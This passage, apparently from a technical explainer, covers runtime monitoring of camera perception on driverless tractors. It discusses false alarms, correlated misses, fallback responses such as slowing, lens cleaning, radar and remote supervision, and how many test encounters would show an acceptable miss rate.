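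In cleaner conditions, a larger share of the alarms is false. If only 1% of images are unsafe, the monitor raises 98 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so two out of three alarms are false. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge for such monitors. A remote operator who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

The share of unsafe images in the test set matters too. If π is that share, then:

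accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Test sets for monitors usually contain many unsafe images, because a test without them would reveal little. If 80% of the images in a test set are unsafe, the three imaginary monitors below would all score 98%, but they would behave very differently in a field where 5% of images are unsafe.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed unsafe images per 10,000 in the field | False alarms per 10,000 in the field |
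|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 91.6% | 2 | 798 |
| 98.0% | 98.0% | 10 | 190 |
| 97.6% | 99.6% | 12 | 38 |

In the same field, a monitor that simply accepted every image would have an accuracy of 95%.

### Errors that come in runs

If the monitor fails to reject ten bad images out of 10,000, the danger depends on whether those ten are consecutive. At ten images per second, a tractor driving at 20 km/h moves 56 centimetres between images. Ten consecutive misses would let it travel 5.6 metres on images the monitor should have rejected, which could be fatal. Ten misses scattered over the roughly quarter of an hour it takes to record 10,000 images may be harmless, because the monitor corrects each one a tenth of a second later.

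They probably come in a row, because mud and glare persist from one picture to the next and the monitor gives nearly identical results for nearly identical pictures. Let *p* be the probability that it misses an unsafe image, and *q* the probability that it misses the next one after a miss. In a simple model where only the previous image matters, the probability of *k* misses in a row is:

*P*(*k*) = *p* × *q*^(*k*−1)

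If the images were independent, *q* would equal *p*. With *p* = 2%, the probability of three misses in a row would be 8 in a million. With *q* = 90%, it is 1.6%, about 2,000 times as high. The probability of ten misses in a row is still nearly 0.8%.

Engineers often suppress false alarms by having the machine react only after several rejected images in a row. This works well against brief disturbances, such as a single puff of chaff. Waiting for five images instead of one adds 0.4 seconds to the reaction time, or 2.2 metres of travel at 20 km/h, and the speed limit has to allow for that. Waiting does not suppress a persistent false alarm, for example when the monitor misclassifies an image of pale, dry soil as over-exposed.

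Dependence between errors also reduces how much evidence a test provides. If images come in runs of *m* and ρ is the correlation between errors within a run, *n* images provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With runs of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, 1,592 images would provide about as much evidence as 152 independent ones.

### What other monitors catch

Image quality is one of several things a monitor can measure. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they examine the network's input image, its internal activity or its output, and concludes that no single type covers every risk. The table compares the main types as they might work on a tractor.

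| Type of monitor | What it is suited to | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Dirt, fog, glare, blur | A sharp image of a person in an unusual posture |
| Distance between distributions | A gradual change, such as a new season or region | A mud splash that lands between two pictures |
| Out-of-distribution score | A single image unlike the training images | An error on a familiar image |
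| Check on the output | A detection that flickers on and off | A person the detector never reports |
| Failure predictor | Conditions in which this detector often misses people | Conditions unlike those it learned from |

*SafeML* is an example of the second type. During training, the software stores how the values of each input feature are distributed. During operation, it collects a buffer of new samples and calculates how far their distribution has moved. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

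*D* = max |*F*(training, *x*) − *F*(field, *x*)| over all values *x*

Here *F* is the share of samples with a value of *x* or less. Suppose 20% of the training images have an average brightness of 80 or less, but 65% of the latest field images do. The gap at that value is 0.45, so *D* is at least 0.45. The system continues if *D* is small, and switches to another method or notifies a person if it is large.

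The buffer makes this method slow. Collecting a hundred images takes ten seconds, and a tractor at 20 km/h covers 56 metres in that time. The method could show that the machine has moved into a region with darker soil than its makers filmed, but it cannot replace a check on each image.

The evidence for *SafeML* also comes from outside camera perception, from small artificial datasets and records of computer network traffic. On one artificial dataset, its accuracy estimates were within about nine percentage points of the lowest true accuracy for the four classifiers that worked well. The estimates were most over-optimistic for the fifth classifier, which most needed a warning. Its lowest true accuracy was 51%, little better than chance, but the estimates ranged from 76% to 99% depending on the distance measure.

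The machine can use out-of-distribution scores to assess single images. One method records the range of values that each neuron in a hidden layer produces on the training images, and raises an alarm if a new image produces a value outside that range. Another trains a second network to compress and rebuild normal images. This network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers a warning. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layers to watch, and reported that several published methods did poorly when other researchers evaluated them.

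Zimmermann and colleagues tested such scores on the task of detecting people, alongside a monitor of their own that predicts failures directly. It compares the internal signals of a YOLO detector with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from a huge number of unlabelled images. The monitor turns each into a list of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

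*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Training pushes *s* towards 1 when the detector finds everyone in an image and lowers it when the detector misses someone. The monitor accepts an image only if *s* exceeds a threshold, which is 0.843 in the full version.

The team tested the new monitor on 2,693 everyday photographs containing people. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the images the new monitor accepted, it found 84.5%. Three out-of-distribution scores, set to the same false-alarm rate, raised this only to 65.1–65.5%. On ordinary photographs, learning from the detector's own mistakes therefore helped much more than checking for unfamiliarity. The detector still missed about one person in six in the images the new monitor accepted. These photographs include crowds and tiny figures, so the rate in a field could be quite different.

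The new monitor's advantage was smaller on images unlike the training photographs. In rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4% of people in the images that the new monitor accepted, compared with 67.3% to 68.3% in those accepted using the three scores. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and paintings, the averages were 34.2% for the new monitor and 32.8% for the best of the three scores.

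Checks on the output are simple to add. If the detector reports a person in four pictures, loses them in the fifth and finds them again in the sixth, software can treat the gap as suspicious. Another check runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Twenty runs of 30 milliseconds each would take 0.6 seconds, longer than the whole reaction time in the earlier examples. If the detector never reports the person, the software has no box whose confidence or consistency it can check. A second sensor can help. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor for perception systems that use both a camera and a laser scanner. Its developers tried it on a model car in a laboratory.

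Few monitors target missed objects, the error that matters most on the tractor. Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 methods in detail, most of which are meant to detect unfamiliar images or deliberate attacks. Only one has missed objects as its stated target, and it works with laser scanner data. None of the 16 was developed on images from farms.

### A learned model that checks a learned model

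A monitor such as the IQSM is itself learned from examples, so the doubts about the detector apply to the monitor too. What matters most is whether the two fail together:

*P*(both fail) = *P*(detector misses the person) × *P*(monitor accepts the image, given the miss)

Suppose the detector misses 5% of people under certain conditions, and the monitor accepts 2% of the images in which the detector misses someone. Both then fail in 0.1% of cases. But if the makers trained both on the same recordings, the same scenes are missing from both training sets, so the monitor may accept more of those images. If it accepts 40% of them, both fail in 2% of cases, 20 times as often.

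The monitor arguably has an easier job than the detector, because fog affects millions of pixels in an image, whereas a person may cover only a few hundred. Ferreira and colleagues also see an advantage in having a separate team develop the monitor, since people with different expertise are less likely to build in the same bias. However, they warn that a monitor with its own neural network can add a new bias if it generalises differently from the detector. Makers can also keep the explicit rules of 2017 as a second check alongside the learned monitor. The rules are crude, but an inspector can verify them, and they don't depend on the monitor's training data.

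Unfamiliar kinds of degradation are a more serious worry. The 2025 test of the IQSM covered four kinds. Dust, chaff, motion blur and dusk are not on the list, although all of them occur in ordinary field work. A direct test would be to leave one kind, such as raindrops, out of training and measure how many unsafe raindrop images the model still rejects. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make an alarm the default response to anything strange. Their method relies on two random lists of 64 numbers almost always being nearly at right angles, which puts *s* close to 0 and makes the monitor reject the image. Real unfamiliar images are not random, though, and the modest results on sketches and bad weather suggest that the default offers limited protection.

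A monitor that gives each image a single score can also miss a small defect in a critical part of the image. The 6 mm splash of mud described earlier hides a patch nearly 6 degrees across. In a camera view 60 degrees wide and 40 degrees high, that is about 1.2% of the image, so the average sharpness and brightness hardly change. Yet the patch can hide an adult standing 20 metres ahead. Scoring regions of the image separately would help, with stricter limits for those that show the tractor's path.

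No image quality monitor can help with a person lying in tall wheat on a clear day. A failure predictor might learn that the detector often misses people in tall wheat and reject images that show it. But it would then reject nearly every image from a ripe field, whether or not anyone was lying there. The makers could achieve the same result more simply by excluding tall wheat from the operational design domain.

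## What should the machine do when it cannot trust its camera?

When a runtime monitor rejects an image, the tractor can stop. It can also keep working by accepting more false alarms, slowing down, cleaning the lens, relying on another sensor or calling a remote supervisor. Each of these milder responses works only against certain triggering conditions, so the control system needs information on what has spoiled the image and how badly.

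### Accepting more false alarms

The mildest response is to lower the detection threshold as the image gets worse. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, tried this on road images at the German Aerospace Center. Their monitor calculates properties of each image such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small neural network then estimates how typical that combination is of the training images. The software uses the logarithm of this likelihood, *L*, to set the threshold:

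threshold = ½ tanh(0.15(*L* − 33)) + ½, but never more than 0.7

The threshold is 0.7 for an image with an *L* of 36, 0.29 at an *L* of 30, and 0.08 at an *L* of 25. In the earlier example, the network gave the person in the evening glare a score of 0.35. The software would discard that detection at a threshold of 0.7 and report it at 0.29. But at 0.29 it would also stop the tractor for the dust cloud that scored 0.30.

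With a YOLO detector, the average share of pedestrians found in each image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. With DETR, a different type of detector, the average share of pedestrians found rose from 60.5% to 62.7%. False alarms remained rare with YOLO, but it still missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image. Some of the gain may also be due to the strict fixed threshold of 0.7 used for comparison, since any lower threshold would have found more people.

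Lowering the threshold helps only if the network gives the person some score. It cannot reveal someone hidden behind a small splash of mud. Such a splash would also barely change a threshold based on the whole image, so Kees and colleagues want to adapt the method to individual parts of the image. If the whole image is ruined, they expect the system to report a pedestrian constantly, so the vehicle never sets off.

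### Slowing down and cleaning the lens

A slower tractor needs less distance to stop, so the network only has to detect people close by. This helps in dust and fog, which hide nearby people less than distant ones. It also helps a little with mud. The splash described earlier hides an adult 20 metres away, but at 5 metres it covers a patch only about half a metre across. Slowing down does not help when the sun has turned part of the image pure white, or when wheat hides someone however close they are.

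It also has a lower limit. With the overhang and safety margin from the earlier examples, a detection distance of 3 metres leaves 1 metre for stopping and allows 4.9 km/h. At 2 metres, the tractor cannot move. Long before that, the implement may be moving too slowly to work the soil properly.

Slowing down takes time too. Suppose a dust cloud cuts the detection distance from 10 metres to 5, and the tractor has to brake from 20 km/h to 10.8. With a half-second reaction time and a deceleration of 3 m/s², it travels 6.4 metres before it reaches the new speed. If the last clear image showed 10 empty metres ahead, the tractor is still within that distance, but someone may have stepped into its path since.

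To clean the lens, the machine needs a wiper, a water jet or compressed air. Cleaning removes dirt and drops but not airborne dust, fog or glare, and wiping can smear half-dry mud across the whole lens. If washing blocks the camera's view for two seconds, a tractor at 10 km/h travels 5.6 metres without a usable image, so it should stop first unless another camera covers the same view. After cleaning, the monitor has to check the image again, and the software should limit the number of cleaning attempts.

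### Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons

The tractor can keep working with another sensor only if that sensor still detects people when the camera does not. Laser scanners (lidar) are a poor choice for dust. Their wavelength, about 0.001 mm, is much smaller than a typical grain of dust, so dust scatters their light much as it scatters daylight. Vehicle radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm and mostly passes through dust, but it gives a coarse picture, and a person reflects much less of its signal than a metal post does. Thermal cameras help in darkness and glare, although warm soil can hide a person from them.

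The Danish Technological Institute's *FusionSafe* project combines camera and radar for off-road machines. According to the institute, sensors that cope with dust, weather and rough ground already exist, but their price limits how many makers use them.

With invented miss rates, the effect of a shared cause looks like this. All three sensors miss the same share of people on average.

| Sensor | Misses in clear air (95% of the time) | Misses in dust (5% of the time) | Average |
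|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.5% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Laser scanner | 0.5% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Radar | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives an estimate that any two of these sensors would both miss a person in about 0.06% of cases. This is correct for the camera and the radar if their misses are otherwise independent. But in dust, the camera and the laser scanner miss the same 16% of people, which raises their overall joint miss rate to 0.8%, about 13 times the estimate. The laser scanner and the radar have the same average score, so a maker who compared them only by that score would not see this difference.

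Sensors can also fail together for reasons other than dust. Two sensors on the same bracket collect the same mud, and two on the same power supply both stop if it fails. Tall wheat hides a person lying in it from every sensor on the cab roof.

### Keeping the learned detector from being the only safeguard

The second sensor also needs its own route to the brakes. If one neural network merges the camera and radar signals, it may learn to ignore weak radar echoes, and the tractor again depends on a single learned component. A simpler channel could apply a fixed rule that inspectors can check, such as stopping for any solid object in the path more than 30 cm high, without identifying it. This rule could miss an adult lying flat, who may be less than 30 cm high, but lowering the limit to 20 cm would make the tractor stop for clods and stubble.

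The simple channel has to search for objects itself because a second sensor has nothing to verify when the first misses an object, as Kees and colleagues point out. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate, layered monitor meant to catch such misses by the AI perception of road vehicles.

When either channel alone can stop the tractor, their false alarms add up. If the camera causes two unnecessary stops an hour and the radar three, the tractor may stop five times. Requiring both channels to agree would avoid most of these stops, but the tractor would then drive on whenever either channel missed the person. With the miss rates in the table, that would happen in almost 5% of cases.

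Robot builders have applied the same separation to software. *Towards Safe Robotic Agricultural Applications* (2023), from universities in Norway and England, starts from a risk assessment of a mowing robot and divides its software into four modules. One carries out the work, one communicates with people, one looks for people and obstacles, and one monitors the other three. The robot must stop working whenever the safety module fails. If the detector sends nothing for a set time, the robot must stop or call for help. This rule catches a detector that has crashed, but not one that is blinded by glare and keeps reporting an empty field. The team tested the safety functions in simulation.

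*Designing a perception system for safe autonomous operations in agriculture* (2019) compared sensor types for full-size farm machines, aiming for at least the lowest performance level (a grade for how reliable a safety function is). In *Design considerations of a perception system* (2023), Lee, Schätzle and colleagues still saw a lack of research on a general approach to designing and assessing such systems.

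The German SafeAI project, which ran until September 2024, built and tested parts of such a system. Strobel (2025), in *Autonomes Fahren bei mobilen Arbeitsmaschinen*, describes the company InMach's share of the work. InMach developed a safety-oriented electronic architecture, ran a YOLO detector and a distance estimator on it, and evaluated cameras, lidar and radar outdoors. Much of the testing took place on municipal vehicles rather than farm machines, and the prototypes were intended as assistance systems. In KAN's *Sicherheit von hochautomatisierten, fahrerlosen mobilen Landmaschinen* (2025), German occupational safety bodies judge the safety level of current assistance systems too low for detecting people around driverless machines.

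### Calling a remote supervisor

A remote supervisor can answer questions that the software cannot. DTN's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) gives the example of a dark strip that could be a ditch or a shadow. The supervisor needs a working data link, a usable picture and enough time. An answer may take many seconds, so the tractor should stop before sending the question.

A supervisor using the same dazzled camera may not see the person in the glare either. A thermal image or a view from another side would help more than a larger screen. The machine also won't alert the supervisor when the detector misses someone and the monitoring software accepts the image.

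Supervisors can run out of time as well. If one person supervises ten tractors, and each tractor requests help six times an hour for a minute at a time, the requests fill the whole hour. Even with half as many requests, tractors will have to wait if several need help at once, which is likely when fog covers all the fields.

### Standstill and its exceptions

Standstill is usually the safe state for a tractor in a field, because the tractor normally has no traffic behind it and can stand there for hours. There are three exceptions to plan for.

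On a slope, the tractor may slide even with its brakes on. If the gradient is *s* and the braked wheels carry a share *b* of the total weight, the friction coefficient between tyres and ground must be at least:

μ = *s* / *b*

On a 20% slope, a machine with 60% of its weight on braked wheels needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.33 to stay put, which wet grass or clay may not provide. Fraunhofer IESE lists hill climbing among the situations in which a machine cannot easily stop and has to continue to avoid severe consequences. The machine might drive slowly to flatter ground that its last good images showed to be empty. Makers can also avoid the problem by excluding steep ground from the operational design domain.

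The implement can injure someone after the wheels have stopped. Mower blades keep turning for several seconds after the drive disengages, and a raised implement can sink or fall. People also approach a stopped tractor to find out why it stopped. The safe state therefore has to include disconnecting the drive to the implement and stopping the implement's moving parts.

KAN asks makers to consider that another machine may drive into the driverless machine's area. If a harvester is following through the same dust, its driver or cameras may not see the stationary tractor. The tractor should switch on warning lights and report its position by radio, and a driverless harvester should stop when it receives the message.

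Restarting is risky too, because a detector that no longer reports a person may be failing to detect someone who is still there. The mowing robot therefore cannot return directly from its hazard state to its safe state when the person is no longer detected. KAN also wants the tractor's protection system to recognise the implement and prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is not safe. This matters more than the view ahead for a person kneeling between the tractor and the implement.

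### Why the cause decides the response

Lee, Schätzle and colleagues presented a fault management system for farm machine perception at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2025. It uses the image quality safety model to diagnose what is wrong with an image. According to MIRMI, the system is meant to support timely countermeasures. A dirty or wet lens is technically a triggering condition rather than a fault, but the machine can manage it in the same way.

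A wrong diagnosis leads to a useless response, as the following examples show.

| Cause | Suitable response | Response that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mud on the lens | Clean the lens | Waiting for the view to clear |
| Raindrops on the lens | Blow or wipe them off repeatedly | Cleaning once while it is still raining |
| Condensation on the lens | Heat the glass | Slowing down, if near people are blurred too |
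| Fog in the air | Slow down, use radar | Cleaning or heating the lens |
| The tractor's own dust | Slow down, or stop until it settles | Adding a laser scanner |
| Low sun ahead | Stop, then work in another direction | Lowering the threshold, if the image is pure white |

Condensation and fog can look alike in a single image, although condensation also blurs near objects. If the software cannot identify the cause, it should first respond in a way that is safe for every likely cause. It can slow or stop the machine, wash the lens once and check whether the image improves.

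The system's reported accuracy of about 98% covers detection and diagnosis together, so it could still often confuse two rarer causes. A table of how often it mistakes each cause for another would be more useful for choosing responses.

The diagnosis also has to reach the part of the machine that acts on it. *Device and Method for Safely Operating an Autonomously Operable Agricultural Machine* (2022), a patent application, describes a unit that sorts recognised faults into classes and sends the class to the machine's controller at regular intervals. Because the messages are regular, the controller can also stop the machine if they cease.

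### What makers of camera-based tractors claim

John Deere sells tillage tractors that detect obstacles with cameras alone. The details below are claims by the company and its managers. According to John Deere (2025), 16 cameras on the cab roof give a view all round the tractor and its implement. The company's product page says the system takes about 100 milliseconds to determine whether an area is safe to drive over.

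In Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025*, Willy Pell, head of Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, says Deere left out lidar because of its cost and because cameras are easy to fit at the factory. The article gives a range of 25 metres and beyond, and a top speed of 19 km/h. With the braking values used earlier, a tractor at that speed needs about 7 metres to stop on dry soil and 12 on wet soil, so 25 metres is ample in clear air. But neither the article nor Deere's release gives a detection distance in dust or reports how often the system misses people.

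The views of the 16 cameras overlap threefold, so one dirty lens does not necessarily leave a gap, but dust in the air can affect all 16. For night work, Deere adds lamps to the implement, and these light up the dust as well as anyone behind it.

Deere's orchard tractor does have lidar. AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits* describes seven cameras and three lidar sensors, with limited quantities available in 2026. Deere's managers say lidar measures depth among dense trees and helps distinguish obstacles from the crop, and that the machine is worth far more to orchard growers than the sensors cost.

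Makers differ more on remote review. *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (Vision Systems Design) reports that when Deere's first autonomous tractor met an unknown object, it stopped, and several people independently reviewed the images before the farmer was notified. For the 2025 version, Deere's technology chief Jahmy Hindman said no teleoperator supports the machine. Farmers receive alerts and live video on a phone, and a Deere manager quoted in AgriNews (2025) says they can also adjust the tool or the speed remotely. It is unclear from Hindman's statement whether anyone at Deere still reviews images after a stop.

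Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* reports that Carbon Robotics, which makes a conversion kit for Deere tractors, instead employs trained staff to watch the tractors and deal with stops, such as when a coyote or an irrigation pipe is in the way. This frees farmers for other work, but the safety of a restart depends on what the staff can see from a distance.

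### The cost of stopping too often

A tractor with a 10-metre implement covers 10 hectares an hour at 10 km/h. If it makes 20 unnecessary three-minute stops in a shift, the farmer loses an hour of work, or 10 hectares. A single false alarm at midnight can stop the tractor for five hours if nobody looks at the phone until five in the morning. John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* advertises night work and one person managing several machines, both of which make long waits more likely.

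Farmers who lose time like this will be tempted to bypass the safeguard by tapping "resume" without looking at the video or choosing a less sensitive setting. If the maker provides these controls, using them this way is reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO 21448, and the safety analysis has to cover it. Repeated needless stops also encourage deliberate tampering, such as altering the software.

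Makers can design the override to limit the harm it could cause. It could apply to one stop only, hold the tractor to walking pace for the next 20 metres, and leave the simple channel active. After a stop caused by a poor image, the tractor could require a view from another camera or a visit to the field before it accepts the command. A general off switch would remove the protection in the conditions that cause the most alarms, when the camera is also least reliable.

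Reducing false alarms would remove much of the temptation. In 2023, DTN reported that Deere collected images whenever a tractor stopped and, with the growers' permission, could use them for training. These images are useful for training a network not to stop for shadows. But a missed person does not stop the tractor, so data gathered at stops will contain many false alarms and few misses. A network trained mainly on such data could learn to stop less often without getting better at detecting people. Deere also used an algorithm to search for new and interesting images during normal driving, which might find some of the misses.

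Fraunhofer IESE argues that worst-case rules restrict machines most of the time because of events that rarely occur. It proposes dynamic risk management, which estimates how likely a dangerous situation is and adjusts the safety settings during operation, within limits that engineers have already shown to be safe. A tractor could then drive faster in the middle of a fenced field than beside a footpath on a Sunday afternoon. But the estimate must not treat a lack of camera detections as evidence that nobody is there, because a camera blinded by evening glare could miss a person and make the field seem safe enough to speed up.

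The mowing robot's developers compared their safety functions by how well they prevented collisions, how long the work took and how often the robot needed human help. If a tractor maker published the same three measures for dust, fog and low sun, a buyer could see how much protection each safeguard provides and how much it disrupts the work.

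## How much testing would show that the system is safe enough?

Testing can show that a driverless tractor probably fails to detect people less often than a chosen limit, but it cannot prove that the tractor will never miss someone. A lower limit requires more trials. To show that the tractor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, the makers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. The limit comes from the acceptance criterion, so the makers must decide how much harm is tolerable before they can plan a test.

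### From collisions per hour to misses per encounter

Suppose a maker has 500 tractors in use, each working 400 hours a year without a driver, and accepts at most one collision with a person every five years across the fleet. The fleet works 200,000 hours a year, so the tolerable rate *h* is one collision per million hours.

To turn this into a requirement for the perception system, the maker has to know how often people get in the way. Call it an encounter when the tractor approaches a person in its path. The system misses the person if it never detects them or detects them too late to stop. If λ is the number of encounters per hour, *p* the probability of a miss and *q* the probability that a missed person fails to get away, then:

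*h* = λ*pq*

*p* = *h* / (λ*q*)

If someone is in the machine's path once every 200 hours and one in five missed people fails to get out of the way, *p* is 0.000001 / (0.005 × 0.2), or 1 in 1,000. Other assumptions give very different limits.

| Situation | Encounters | Missed people who fail to get away | Highest acceptable miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary field | One per 200 hours | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
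| Field beside a footpath | One per 20 hours | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fenced field | One per 2,000 hours | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary field, people who cannot move | One per 200 hours | All | 1 in 5,000 |

All these inputs are invented, and a real maker would have trouble replacing them with measured values. Nobody has much reason to count how often people walk in front of tractors, because drivers stop for them. A maker could fit thermal cameras to ordinary tractors for a few seasons and count the encounters before designing the test. The table also shows that a fence that cuts encounters to a tenth relaxes the requirement on the network tenfold. This helps as much as making the network ten times better, and may cost less.

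The network can meet a single limit for everyone and still often miss one group, such as people lying down, so the makers also need a limit for each such group.

### Three thousand encounters without a miss

If the tractor misses each person with probability *p*, and the encounters are independent, the probability of getting through *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually want this to be at most 5% for a tractor that is exactly at the limit, so that an unsafe one rarely passes by luck:

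(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. More generally, after *n* encounters without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss probability is about 3/*n*. A tractor whose miss probability is at or above this bound would miss at least once in 95% or more of tests of this length. The bound does not mean that the tractor is 95% likely to be safe.

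If one miss occurs, the makers need about 4,700 encounters in total to support the same claim, and if two occur, they need about 6,300. A good tractor can also fail the original test, because even a rare miss may occur in 3,000 encounters.

| True miss probability | Chance of 3,000 encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |

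A maker who wants to be fairly confident of passing needs a tractor about 30 times better than the limit. Repeating a failed test until the tractor passes would defeat the purpose, because a tractor that misses 1 in 1,000 people has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the maker retrains the network after a miss, the encounters from the old network no longer count in full.

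Existing test protocols for farm robots are far smaller. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) compares the Japanese and French ones. The Japanese protocol uses one standard obstacle for both people and objects. ISO 18497-4 defines this obstacle, which is meant to represent a seated person. The French protocol has a separate test with a heated child dummy, which is placed standing, lying along the robot's direction of travel and lying across it. KAN also wants tests with child dummies and with dummies lying down.

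These positions are well chosen, but a robot that stops once for each of the three could still have a miss probability of 63%, since a robot with that miss probability would pass all three about one time in 20. Ten successful repeats lower this upper bound to 26%. Such a test can expose a serious weakness, but it is much too short to show that misses are rare.

### Video frames and repeated runs

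The formula should use the number of encounters, not the number of pictures, because neighbouring pictures are nearly identical and the extra ones provide very little evidence of how the network would perform with a different person. A camera that takes ten pictures a second delivers 3,000 in five minutes, but if each approach lasts ten seconds, those pictures show only 30 encounters. Thirty encounters without a miss give an upper bound of about 10%, which is 100 times the limit.

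Separate encounters can also be correlated. Suppose testers stage 50 encounters a day for 60 days, using the same mannequin and field all day. If the correlation between encounters on the same day is 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for runs of images. The upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 170. For the same effort, the testers would learn more from additional fields, days and people than from more runs past the same mannequin.

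The encounters also have to come from the same mix of conditions the tractor works in. If 30 of the 3,000 took place in low sun, the test shows only that the miss probability in low sun is probably below about 10%.

### The supply of trials

Some test conditions occur for only a few weeks a year. For example, a maker may want to test the tractor driving into a low sun beside ripe wheat, which is in the field for about three weeks before harvest. If ten of those evenings are clear, the sun is low enough for an hour on each, and an approach takes three minutes to set up and run, the maker can collect 200 encounters a year at one site. Collecting 3,000 would take 15 harvests at that site, or one harvest at 15 sites.

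Makers need fewer test encounters if they make the test harder than ordinary work. For example, they might use only people in brown coats, at the full detection distance and in dust. If the tractor is ten times as likely to miss someone in these conditions as in an average encounter, 300 encounters without a miss provide as much evidence as 3,000 ordinary ones. But the factor of ten needs justification, and a network may also fail in scenes that look easy.

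Dividing the requirement between two sensors can also reduce the testing needed, but again only if the two fail independently. A camera and a radar that each miss 1 person in 32 would then together miss about 1 in 1,000, and each sensor would need only about 95 encounters to support its claim. If the makers cannot assume independence, they need thousands of encounters to measure how often both sensors miss the same person.

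### An automated track in a field

The German project AI-TEST-FIELD was based partly on the idea that a machine that runs trials by itself can be ready to test whenever fog arrives. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, ran the project with the Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences and the machinery makers Krone and LEMKEN. According to DFKI's announcement, *Reliable environment perception for machines on the field*, the project began in January 2021 with nearly two million euros from the agriculture ministry, and the inspection company TÜV Nord advised it. It was planned for three years but lasted until September 2025.

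The university built a carrier that moves laser scanners, radar, ultrasound sensors and two types of depth camera along rails through a test field. Because the carrier follows the same route each time, engineers can compare a run in fog with a run past the same objects in clear air. *AI-TEST-FIELD* (Krause, Iqbal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the field can represent typical conditions after tillage, mowing or harvest.

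Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues (2024) derived their tests from the possible causes of failure, as SOTIF requires. In *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems*, they report analysing which triggering conditions expose a system's insufficiencies, then using these to define the scenarios and the parameters to vary. For low sun, for example, the parameters might be the sun's height, the direction of travel and the distance to a mannequin. The team ran both individual trials and continuous long-term ones. The long-term trials matter because conditions such as fog can't be scheduled.

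An evaluation pipeline then processes the recordings. Engineers can select runs from particular conditions, such as rain, and apply several detection algorithms to them. They can also try a new network on old recordings without waiting for it to rain again. But if they keep choosing networks by their results on the same recordings, those recordings gradually become training data, and the makers need new ones for the final test.

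Checking the results requires labels, which normally take a lot of manual work. *Towards Auto-Generated Ground Truth for Evaluation of Perception Systems in Agriculture* (Krause, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes surveying the position of each stationary object with RTK, a form of satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. Software then calculates where the object should appear in each sensor's data and draws a box there. Besides saving work, this helps safety testing because it labels objects that nobody can see in the image, such as a mannequin obscured by dust, which a person labelling by hand may overlook just as the network does. The method needs an accurate orientation for the sensor, since an error of half a degree shifts a box by 17 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. It also works only for objects that stay where they were surveyed.

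*A Tool Set for Development and Testing of Perception Systems in Agriculture* (Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tools produced a broad set of recordings of comparable scenarios in different weather and vegetation, which makes it possible to study how both affect sensors. In its short final report, *Sachbericht Teil I*, LEMKEN concludes that many different environmental conditions affect the detection of people. It adds that the result depends on the sensor, the algorithm and the combination of the two, so a maker cannot test a camera once and then use it with any network. Even with an automated track and almost five years to work with, LEMKEN found the relevant conditions hard to plan for, and some were rare or seasonal.

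The short report gives these findings without miss rates, so readers cannot tell how close any sensor came to a limit such as 1 in 1,000. The project's goal was also very broad. In an interview with the German agricultural industry association IVA (2024), Joachim Hertzberg, whose DFKI department led the work, spoke of datasets that represent all the conditions that occur in the field. One track can cover many more conditions than an afternoon of testing with a tractor, but it has one soil, one climate and a limited range of crops.

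A carrier on rails also differs from a tractor in that it does not pull a harrow through dry soil or bounce over furrows. Krause and colleagues call track tests only one pillar of an evaluation, and the project also recorded data on real machines during mowing and tillage. LEMKEN worked to make data from the track as comparable as possible with data from a real machine.

Researchers in Osnabrück later took the measuring equipment to the machine instead. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* (2025) presents a transportable setup, and Barrelmeyer, Jose and Stiene (2026) extend the idea to several moving objects at once. They found that existing methods often rely on stationary sites, test individual sensors or allow only one object.

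### Measuring the area a sensor really covers

The most detailed published test design comes from Agro-Safety, another Osnabrück project. In *REDA*, Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) tested whether a sensor covers the area it is supposed to monitor. They set up an outdoor test stand beside a farm silo and moved both the sensors and a dummy around it. They modified the dummy, a child-sized model from car testing, so that sensors would respond to it much as they do to a real person.

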